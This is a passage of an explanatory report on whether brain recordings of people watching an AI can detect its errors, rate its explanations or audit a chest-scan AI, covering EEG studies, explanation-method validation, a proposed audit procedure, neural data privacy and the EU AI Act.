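When readers recognised a falsehood, their brains responded differently to the false word than to words in accurate sentences. The difference began about 0.1 seconds after the word appeared, in signals linked to attention. It continued at around 0.4 seconds, when the brain normally responds more strongly to words that don't fit their context, and at around 0.6 seconds, when people reconsider what they have read. When readers missed a falsehood, the researchers found no significant difference from accurate text at any stage. They calculated that the study had a good chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, but it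 could have missed a smaller one.

Next they trained decoders to detect falsehoods from the EEG. The table shows the results for readers whose data were not used in training, and the range covers three types of decoder. The measure is AUC, the probability that a decoder gives a higher score to a random item from one group than to a random item from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

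| What the decoder had to tell apart | Single words | Whole sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised falsehoods and accurate text | 0.80–0.86 | 0.85–0.98 |
| Missed falsehoods and accurate text | 0.50–0.52 | 0.54–0.57 |
| Recognised and missed falsehoods | 0.46–0.54 | 0.47–0.50 |

Zhu and colleagues found that the EEG decoders were very good at detecting falsehoods that the reader had recognised and close to useless for the rest.

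The last row of the table is odd, though. The decoder had more trouble telling missed falsehoods from recognised ones than telling accurate text from recognised ones. The two tasks should be about equally hard if missed falsehoods produce the same brain response as accurate text. The most likely reason is that the decoder had so few missed falsehoods to learn from. If so, the poor results in the middle row are also weaker evidence than they appear. The averaged brain responses provide some evidence that recognised and missed falsehoods do differ, since the differences were significant at three of the four stages.

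Zhu and colleagues suggest that readers may subconsciously register a conflict even when they miss the falsehood, because responses to missed and recognised falsehoods did not differ significantly at around 0.4 seconds. If so, an alarm could catch mistakes that the person doesn't know they have seen. But the difference between missed and recognised falsehoods narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.057 over the centre of the head), while the difference between missed falsehoods and accurate text was far from significant (*p* = 0.56 at the same place, before correction for multiple tests). The data therefore fit at least as well with readers not registering the conflict.

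### The observer's judgement

The decoders' best scores come only from trials on which the reader was right. The researchers compared falsehoods that readers had recognised with accurate text that they had accepted. An AUC of 0.98 is impressive for EEG, but the readers' own key presses would have scored 1 on these trials because all the wrong answers had been excluded.

The same problem affects a comparison in the study's appendix, where the EEG method scored 0.93 and four automatic hallucination detectors scored between 0.85 and 0.89. The researchers attribute the advantage partly to averaging the brain responses of all 27 people. A fairer comparison would have been with a vote among the same 27 people, which requires no brain recordings.

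The brain response may not be specific to errors. Participants had been told to look for mismatches, so a false word was also a target. Zhu and colleagues note that earlier experiments found similarly large responses to words that answered a question or were relevant to a search. This is the problem Poldrack described, that more than one mental process can produce the same signal. Someone reading an AI's text for ordinary purposes would not be looking for errors, so their response might be weaker.

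The EEG therefore reflects the reader's judgement. It is informative about the AI to the extent that the reader is right, but it contains no information about how the AI produced the sentence. If the hospital's AI correctly flags a tumour because of the printed label, the radiologist has no reason to object, so the alarm does not go off.

### How many alarms would be right

In an invented example of decoder accuracy, an AI makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong. The decoder detects 75% of the errors that the radiologist notices and raises an alarm on 20% of all other decisions.

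If the radiologist notices every error, the decoder catches 37.5 of them on average. It also raises false alarms on 190 of the 950 correct decisions, or 20%, so only 16% of its 227.5 alarms are right. The decoder isn't especially bad, since an alarm is 3.75 times as likely after a noticed error as after a correct decision. Most alarms are false because correct decisions are 19 times as common as errors.

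Now suppose the radiologist notices only 60% of the errors, or 30 of them. The decoder catches 22.5 of these. It can't distinguish the 20 unnoticed errors from correct decisions, so it raises an alarm on 4 of them by chance. That makes 26.5 alarms on errors and 190 on correct decisions. Only 12% of alarms are right, and 47% of the errors raise no alarm.

The hospital could instead ask the radiologist to press a button after noticing an error. The table assumes that the radiologist always does so, and sometimes also presses it for other decisions:

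| Method | Alarms on errors | Alarms on correct decisions | Alarms that are right | Errors with no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, all errors noticed | 37.5 | 190 | 16% | 25% |
| EEG, 60% noticed | 26.5 | 190 | 12% | 47% |
| Button, 60% noticed, pressed for 20% of other decisions | 34 | 190 | 15% | 32% |
| Button, 60% noticed, pressed for 5% of other decisions | 31 | 47.5 | 39% | 38% |

The button does better than the EEG decoder even if the radiologist presses it wrongly as often as the decoder raises false alarms, because the decoder misses some errors that the radiologist notices. If the radiologist presses it wrongly less often than that, the button does much better.

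The EEG alarm would still be better than choosing decisions to check at random. If the hospital sent 217 randomly chosen decisions for a second opinion, it would find about 11 errors, whereas the 217 or so decisions the alarm flagged would include 26 or 27. The hospital could also raise the decoder's threshold to reduce false alarms, but the alarm would then miss more errors.

A hospital could also have two radiologists watch the AI, and act only when both their decoders raise an alarm. If both radiologists noticed every error and the decoders' mistakes were independent, this would catch 56% of errors and raise false alarms on only 4% of correct decisions, so about 43% of alarms would indicate real errors. But two radiologists with similar training would probably overlook many of the same tumours, and the hospital would have to pay both of them to watch.

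EEG would have an advantage over the button if people often noticed errors without reporting them. A junior radiologist might hesitate to contradict an AI that is usually right, or might need both hands for a procedure. A surgeon might want a machine to stop sooner than anyone could press a button. To show such an advantage, researchers would have to find errors that the EEG revealed but people didn't report. The closest example is the falsehoods that readers missed in Zhu and colleagues' study, which the decoders could hardly detect. However, those readers had no reason to hide their doubts, so we can't conclude much from the experiment about people who do.

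### Disagreement and trust

People's brains can also respond to an AI's answer when the AI has made no mistake. In one EEG experiment on trust, 34 people looked at 560 faces and judged whether each was a photograph of a real person or made by an AI. After each judgement, they saw an answer they believed came from another AI. The answers actually came from a script that agreed with them 75% of the time.

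When the "AI" disagreed, the participants' EEG showed a larger dip at about 0.3 seconds and a larger rise between about 0.4 and 0.8 seconds, much like the response to an observed mistake. But the faces were so hard to judge that people were right only about half the time, and the script took no account of the truth. When it disagreed with them, it was therefore as likely to be right as wrong. In the terms used earlier for the alarm,

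P(response | AI wrong) ≈ P(response | AI right)

and the response is worthless for finding errors, however accurately a decoder detects it. Borderline chest scans, where a second opinion is most valuable, could present a milder version of the same problem.

The participants also rated the AI's reliability after each block of 28 faces. The rate of agreement was the same in every block, yet some people's ratings rose or fell considerably. These changes correlated with changes in EEG activity recorded while people were still judging the face, before the AI's answer appeared. The researchers suggest that people based their ratings partly on confidence in their own judgements. The relationship also differed between individuals. At one electrode, it was positive for 25 people and negative for 9.

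Any EEG sign of trust in the hospital's AI might therefore depend more on how confident the radiologist felt that morning than on what the AI did.

### Mental effort and heat maps

Other researchers have recorded the brain activity of people using an AI's explanations. Explanations are meant to help people rely on an AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, but results have been mixed, according to *Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance* (Zhang, Ketenci Argın and colleagues, 2024).

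Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, tested 11 experienced air traffic controllers and 10 students near the end of their training. An algorithm proposed ways to keep aircraft apart, such as turning one left at a certain point. In one condition, controllers saw only the proposal, and in the other they saw a heat map of many routes the algorithm had tried, with safe ones in green and dangerous ones in red.

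The researchers estimated mental workload from eight electrodes as

workload = θ (front of the head) / α (back of the head)

where θ and α are the strengths of two brain rhythms. The slower one, θ, tends to increase with mental effort, and α tends to decrease. Workload was lower with the heat map (*p* = 0.034), though the difference accounted for only 1.6% of the total variation in the scores, most of which was between individuals. Controllers also said they would be more willing to use the system (*p* = 0.048). An EEG measure of acceptance did not differ significantly, and neither did their ratings of how much the system would improve their work.

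In interviews, the experts preferred the version without the heat map. They worried that the map would clutter the display and hide critical information. They also thought that the plain version let them resolve conflicts faster. An evaluation based only on the EEG would have missed these objections.

The heat map might have lowered workload by making the proposal easier to understand, or by reassuring controllers so that they checked it less carefully. To distinguish these explanations, a study would need to include some bad proposals and test whether controllers with the heat map still caught them.

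For a University of Maryland dissertation, *The Effect of Explanations from a Robot Teammate on Humans*, Packy (2025) recorded EEG as people judged explanations of varying correctness, before and after learning the task being explained. Packy concluded that learning the task reduced the mental effort needed to process an explanation's quality. Low measured effort could therefore come from a good explanation or from a listener who knows the task well.

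The controllers' heat map partly reflects how the algorithm works, because it shows routes that the algorithm tried. But its colours show only whether aircraft stay far enough apart, and the algorithm also favoured shorter routes and fewer instructions to pilots. The map can therefore explain why the algorithm rejected a dangerous route, but not why it chose one safe route over another. The EEG could not have revealed this limitation, since a controller who mistook the map for a complete explanation might have found it very easy to use.

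### An early score for explanations

The idea of rating explanations by EEG goes back at least to 2019, when a team at the South Korean university KAIST proposed a measure called explanatory efficacy. In *Improved explanatory efficacy on human affect and workload through interactive process* (Kim, Koh and colleagues, 2019), 24 people used a film recommender that gave reasons for its choices, such as a film's genre or director. The reasons came from LIME, a familiar method. The new feature was a set of sliders that let one group correct the system by changing how much each reason counted. The other group could only click "Like" or "Dislike".

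After each round, users judged ten of the reasons. Each judgement scored +1 if the user called the reason correct or −1 if not, multiplied by the user's confidence from 1 to 9. The total *x* could therefore range from −90 to +90. The efficacy score was

ξ = *a* × 1 / (1 + e^(−*kx*))

where *a* is the number of recommended films that the user liked. With the published value of *k* = 90, the fraction is almost exactly 1 for any positive total and almost exactly 0 for any negative one. In effect, the score is the number of liked films, provided that the user agreed with the reasons on balance.

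Efficacy rose more in the group with sliders, and the balance of activity between the left and right sides of the brain differed between the groups. The team proposed using that balance to measure efficacy without questionnaires. But only one group was adjusting sliders, which could itself affect the EEG. Correlations between efficacy and activity at single electrodes were mostly weak on average, and ranged from clearly negative in some people to clearly positive in others.

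A larger problem is that users could not see how the recommender worked, so "correct" meant only that a reason seemed right to them. Suppose it recommended *Deadpool* mainly because it had classified the user as a fan of horror films. A user who likes the film for its superhero would confidently mark "horror" wrong and "superhero" correct, even though "horror" is the faithful explanation. An EEG measure that matched these judgements perfectly would also rate the false explanation higher.

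### A persuasive false explanation

The same thing could happen with the hospital's two heat maps, one highlighting the label that the AI relied on and the other a nodule that it ignored. With invented readings for the two rhythms, a radiologist's responses might be:

| Map | Faithful | θ | α | Workload (θ/α) | Trust in the AI, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights the nodule | No | 6 | 4 | 1.5 | 85 |
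| Highlights the label | Yes | 7 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 30 |

The false map takes less effort because it agrees with what the radiologist has already seen. The true map is puzzling, and it rightly makes the radiologist trust the AI less. If the hospital chose the map that produced less effort and more trust, it would choose the false one and keep using an AI that reads labels. Using an error alarm would lead to the same choice, since a radiologist is more likely to react to a highlighted label than to a highlighted nodule.

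The readers in Zhu and colleagues' study could catch a false sentence because they had just seen the photograph it described. A radiologist looking at a heat map can see the scan but not the AI's processing, so they can't check the map against that processing. Their brain response can show that the map surprises them but not that it is false, even with better EEG equipment.

Erasing the label from the scan, as in the editing test described earlier, would show which map was right. If several maps passed such tests, EEG measures of effort might help choose the one that tires radiologists least, although recording staff at work would raise questions of consent and privacy.

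## Principles for explaining or auditing AI with brain data

Nobody appears to have published principles specifically for explaining AI decisions with brain data. The closest is Jia's set of tests for whether a language model matches the brain, but these concern similarity rather than explanation. The hospital could also draw on principles from work on AI explanations in general, AI that analyses brain data, and medical devices that stimulate the brain.

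### The NIST principles

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government's measurement agency. Writing for NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out four requirements for any AI system that has to explain itself:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its output or its process. This principle sets no standard of quality.
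- Meaningful: the intended audience understands the explanation.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output. This is close to what other researchers call faithfulness.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough. A program that identifies birds should give no species for a picture of an apple, or for a bird too blurred to recognise.

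A score showing that one layer of the hospital's AI matches a radiologist's visual cortex would meet the first requirement, which almost anything meets. The score would mean little to a patient, and it would be an accurate explanation only if someone had shown that the layer's match with the brain was related to the flag. To respect the limits of its knowledge, the hospital would also have to withhold such explanations for cases unlike those it had tested, such as children's scans if it had tested only adults'.

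The requirements can conflict. A full account of a model's processing may be accurate but useless to a patient, while a one-line summary is clear but omits most of the processing. Phillips and colleagues accept that the right balance depends on the situation. In an emergency, it is enough for a tornado warning to give people a reason to take cover without explaining why forecasters expect a tornado.

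### How well people meet the same requirements

NIST's report also examines how well people explain their own decisions, which matters when using a radiologist as the standard for an AI.

People readily give reasons for their decisions, but having to do so can make those decisions worse, perhaps because experts' skills become automatic and hard to put into words. Listeners also often misunderstand the reasons. One body of research found that most of the ways forensic scientists explain evidence mislead or confuse jurors. Phillips and colleagues conclude that people do not reliably meet the requirement that explanations be accurate, citing choice blindness and evidence that people misreport which facial features they use to recognise someone. In later experiments by Morris and colleagues, however, people often reported accurately how they had weighed the features of homes.

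The report also cites evidence that neural markers of a decision can appear up to 10 seconds before the person is aware of deciding. A signal that predicts a choice doesn't necessarily reveal the reason for it, so this evidence alone isn't enough to favour brain recordings over self-reports.

People are better at knowing their limits. They are poor at estimating their ability relative to others, but their confidence in a particular answer predicts better than chance whether it is right. The hospital can get that information by asking them how confident they are.

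### Testing methods on known answers

Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, give a strong reason to test any explanation method on cases where the answer is already known. They studied networks that read MRI scans of brain anatomy from about 45,000 people. The scans were the AI's input, like the hospital's chest scans, not brain recordings of someone watching an AI.

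The team first showed that attribution methods can contradict each other. They trained a network to estimate people's age from brain scans and applied it to patients with multiple sclerosis. One method suggested that the network relied on the brain's fluid-filled ventricles more for these patients than for healthy people, and another suggested less.

To find out which methods to trust, the researchers designed tasks in which only one part of the brain could provide the answer. Predicting the size of a structure isn't good enough, because a network could estimate it from the size of the whole head. They therefore took the measured size *m* and subtracted whatever they could predict from other structures:

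*c* = *m* − (β₁*p*₁ + … + βₖ*p*ₖ)

The *p*s summarise measurements of other structures, and regression estimates the βs and a constant, which is omitted here. The remainder *c* is specific to the chosen structure. When the team erased that structure from the scans, the network could barely predict *c*. An explanation that highlighted another part of the brain was therefore wrong.

They also invented diseases that depended on two separate regions, and used real lesions in known positions. Two of the most popular methods failed. GradCAM, which builds a heat map from one of a network's last layers, often missed the right region. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the layers, highlighted large areas that had nothing to do with the task. SmoothGrad, a simpler method that averages gradients over several noisy copies of the image, consistently found the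 right areas.

The ranking reversed on ordinary photographs. Siegel and colleagues think the two failed methods suit objects with sharp outlines, which brain scans mostly lack. The choice of test also seems to matter. Muzellec and colleagues got their best results on photographs with a method much like SmoothGrad, but they judged it by how networks responded to masked images.

The hospital therefore can't assume that a method validated on photographs, or even on brain scans, will work on chest scans. SmoothGrad was also less precise about complicated patterns in one person's scan, which matters because the hospital wants to explain one scan at a time.

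### Guarding against false positives

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found voxels that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, but it had tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 unrelated voxels and a 5% threshold, about 500 would pass by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining AI have a similar problem, because many produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. It recommends that researchers state in advance what question an explanation should answer, report how uncertain it is, and run the same analysis on a randomised network. For the hospital, an explanation of the trained AI should be clearly stronger than the one the method produces for an untrained copy. Passing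 this test wouldn't prove the explanation right, because several incompatible explanations can fit one network equally well.

Liu and colleagues reached overlapping conclusions in their August 2026 editorial about AI that analyses neural data. They want explanations that:

- hold up across different groups of people, equipment and ways of processing the data
- connect several levels of description, such as brain regions, behaviour and clinical outcomes
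- rest on interventions that can separate causes from correlates
- come with measures of uncertainty, rules for handling the data and evaluation by people.

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) shows how much the interventions matter. It tested three large AI models that read EEG on five clinical tasks, looking for 63 features that experts already use, which gives 945 combinations of model, task and feature. The models' internal states contained the feature in about 90% of the combinations, but erasing each feature showed that the models used it in only about 69%. An auditor who assumed that the models used every feature they contained would have been wrong about at least a fifth of the combinations.

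Jia's contribution is a strict rule for combining evidence. A match between a model and the brain counts as alignment only if

*G* = *g*₁ × *g*₂ × *g*₃ × *g*₄ × *c* × ρ = 1

Each term is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The four *g*s are the four tests described earlier, *c* is surviving the controls, and ρ is replication. One failure makes the product zero, so a high prediction score can't compensate for it. In Jia's data, 196 of 414 comparisons beat simple features, but none also beat the tougher controls. The rule prevents many false positives but misses some real matches. Even a match that passed would show a likeness only in function and information, as *XAI2Brain* cautions.

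### Adding predictions that people can check

In *Verifiability as a Complement to AI Explainability*, Patil and Heinrichs doubt that explanations will keep up with the growing complexity of AI. They point out that the expert systems of the 1980s struggled partly because experts couldn't describe how they made decisions, and that people now expect AI to provide explanations they can't give themselves.

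One way to audit an AI is to have it make extra predictions that people can check. A network that predicts Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan could also predict the patient's age and sex, which the doctor already knows. If it gets those wrong, the doctor has a reason to distrust the diagnosis.

Patil and Heinrichs argue that if the predictions are fairly independent of each other, the AI is unlikely to get them all wrong. But if errors about age were completely unrelated to errors about disease, a correct age would be no evidence about the diagnosis. Suppose the hospital's AI misdiagnoses 5% of scans and misjudges the patient's age on 10%. If the errors were unrelated, the rate of misdiagnosis would be 5% whether or not the age was right. If half the misdiagnoses came with a wrong age, the rate would be 25% for scans with a wrong age (0.025 / 0.10) and about 3% for the others (0.025 /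 0.90). The hospital would have to measure how the two kinds of error are related before relying on the check.

They also suggest checking that the AI cannot predict things that should be irrelevant. The hospital could train decoders to detect the printed label from the AI's internal states. If every reasonable decoder performed at chance, the AI probably wasn't using the label. A decoder that did better than chance would show only that the AI might be using it.

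Patil and Heinrichs acknowledge that choosing the right extra predictions is hard, that adding them may reduce accuracy, and that the AI would remain opaque.

### Explanations for their users

Schopp, D'Imperio and colleagues argue in *Clinically Meaningful Explainability for NeuroAI* (2026) that an explanation should help its user act. They write about AI that adjusts brain stimulators, for example in Parkinson's disease. In a review they cite, only about 9% of studies in this area used any explanation method. They suspect that the available methods show the structure of an algorithm, which isn't what clinicians want.

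In their view, a neurologist needs to know which of the patient's data led to the recommended settings, how similar settings have worked before and what the risks are. A regulator needs traceable documentation, and a patient needs a short explanation before giving informed consent. By this standard, a similarity score would be of little use to any of them.

Schopp and colleagues hold that a technically precise explanation fails ethically if it undermines the clinician's confidence. This could cause problems, because a faithful heat map that highlighted the printed label *should* undermine that confidence. They would presumably agree, since they also require explanations to be scientifically valid and trust to be justified.

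The table shows what each proposal was written for and what it would mean for an audit of the chest-scan AI.

| Source | Written for | What the auditor would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Phillips and colleagues | AI explanations in general | State which scans the audit covers, and report in terms its readers understand |
| *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | AI explanations in general | Repeat the analysis on an untrained copy |
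| Patil and Heinrichs | Opaque AI in general | Check the AI on questions with known answers |
| Siegel and colleagues | AI that reads brain scans | Test the method on known cases first |
| Liu and colleagues | AI that analyses neural data | Repeat it with other people and equipment, and intervene on the model |
| Schopp and colleagues | AI in brain stimulators | Give doctors, patients and regulators different reports |
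| Jia | Comparing language models with brains | Require every test to succeed |

### An audit of the chest-scan AI

Brain data would be most useful for finding shortcuts that nobody has suspected, unlike the printed label. Auditors might look for pairs of scans that produce similar responses in the AI but different responses in radiologists' brains, then find out what those scans share. The numbers in this example are assumptions, not published recommendations.

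1. An outside auditor writes down the question, the analysis and the pass marks before recording anything.
2. Thirty-six radiologists from several other hospitals view 120 chest scans in an fMRI scanner, four times each, in shuffled order. Biopsies or later examinations have already established the right diagnoses.
3. For each of the 7,140 pairs of scans, the auditor calculates how different the brain responses are in areas that recognise objects, and how different the AI's internal states are.
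4. The auditor picks the 50 pairs that the AI treats as most alike relative to the brains. A radiologist who hasn't seen the AI's verdicts suggests what each pair has in common, such as a faint grid left by one machine.
5. The auditor takes 100 new scans that contain the suspected feature and that the AI has flagged, removes the feature, and counts how many flags disappear.

fMRI suits this purpose because its slowness matters little when the auditor is comparing images, whereas an observer's EEG would reveal only mistakes that the observer noticed. Because the radiologists will remember repeated scans, the recordings would show how they see a scan and not how they first diagnosed it.

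The number of radiologists comes from a common approximation. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect at the usual 5% threshold, a study needs about

*n* = (2.8 / *d*)²

people, where *d* is the effect divided by how much it varies between people. A medium effect of 0.5 requires about 31, and 36 allows for some unusable recordings. A pilot study would have to show whether 0.5 is realistic.

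The audit also needs controls. An untrained copy of the AI should not lead the auditor to the same features. When the auditor replaces the AI's internal states with one radiologist's brain data, that data should match the other radiologists' data well. If it doesn't, the recordings are too noisy to use. Brightness and other simple features should not account for the chosen pairs. In step 5, the auditor should also erase an irrelevant patch of the same size, in case the AI reacts to the editing itself.

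Before examining the real AI, the auditor would try the procedure on 20 specially trained copies. Ten would rely on shortcuts that a colleague had planted and kept secret, and the 120 scans would have to include those shortcuts. The procedure would pass if it sorted at least 15 copies correctly, which would happen by guessing only about 2% of the time. Otherwise the audit would stop.

The result would count against the AI if at least 5 of the 100 flags disappeared when the auditor removed something that medical guidelines don't accept as evidence, but not when the auditor erased the irrelevant patch. A mismatch with the brain would never be enough by itself. Five out of 100 would suggest a true rate of roughly 2% to 11%. If no flags disappeared, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and that limit would apply only to the features tested.

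Only step 5 shows what the AI relies on, and it needs no brain data. The brain recordings only suggest features the AI might rely on, and asking the same radiologists to sort the scans by similarity is a cheaper way to find such features. If sorting exposed as many of the planted shortcuts as the recordings did, the hospital should skip the recordings. They would be worth their cost only if they revealed differences that radiologists register but don't report.

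### Consent and mental privacy

A brain recording made to audit an AI could also reveal that a radiologist was tired or inattentive, or had overlooked a tumour. The radiologist's employer or a patient's lawyer might want that information.

In November 2025, the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. Smedley (2025), writing for UNESCO's UK commission, reports that it entered into force on 12 November. UN News (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance that countries can base their own policies on.

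A UNESCO booklet from January 2026 summarises the Recommendation's provisions on work. Employers should consult workers and decide with them before introducing neurotechnology. Each worker should actively opt in and be free to withdraw at any time. Employers should not use the data for purposes workers haven't agreed to, or share it outside the business without their explicit approval. The Recommendation also covers other data that can reveal mental states, so these provisions would still apply if an employer replaced the brain scanner with an eye tracker.

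Consent is doubtful if a radiologist fears that refusing will harm their career. This is one reason to recruit from other hospitals and to keep individual results from the volunteers' employers. The auditor could also delete the raw recordings after calculating the differences between scans, but then nobody else could check the analysis.

Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* lists proportionality among the Recommendation's principles, which means that neurotechnology use should be appropriate to its purpose. If the hospital could answer its question by editing scans or sorting them at a desk, recording people's brains would be hard to justify.

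Colorado and California amended their privacy laws in 2024 to treat neural data as sensitive, though such laws differ in which organisations they bind and whether they protect employees. According to the International Brain Initiative's *Operationalizing Responsible AI Processing of Brain Data*, experts met in Germany in July 2026 to begin drafting a practical toolkit with more detailed guidance, which they planned to send out for review in September.

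### Whose brain sets the standard

The audit's results could depend on which radiologists took part, since people who trained together may share habits, including bad ones. An average can also hide differences between radiologists. Suppose two scans show shadows of the same shape in different parts of the lung. If half the radiologists' brains respond mainly to shape, the distance between the brain responses to the two scans might be 0.2 for that half and 0.8 for the rest. The average of 0.5 would be wrong for everyone, so the auditor should report the spread as well.

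Choosing radiologists by how often biopsies have confirmed their diagnoses would be better than choosing by seniority. But even the best radiologists' brain activity shows only how they respond to scans, not what an AI should base its decisions on. Medical guidelines are a better standard for that than an average of 36 brain scans, because doctors and patients can read the guidelines, ask for the evidence and argue for changes.

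### The patient's right to an explanation

Patients may have a legal claim to an explanation as well. Górski quotes Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that a person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only to certain high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, and only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

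An AI that reads chest scans would probably count as high-risk because it is a medical device. The Act covers medical devices in a different annex, so Article 86 may not apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so the right to an explanation may not yet have much practical effect.

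Where the right does apply, the hospital would have to tell the patient what role the AI played and the main reasons for the diagnosis. For example, it could say that the AI flagged the scan, that a radiologist then found a nodule with an irregular edge, and that guidelines recommend a biopsy for such nodules. A recording of the radiologist's brain would not replace any part of this explanation.
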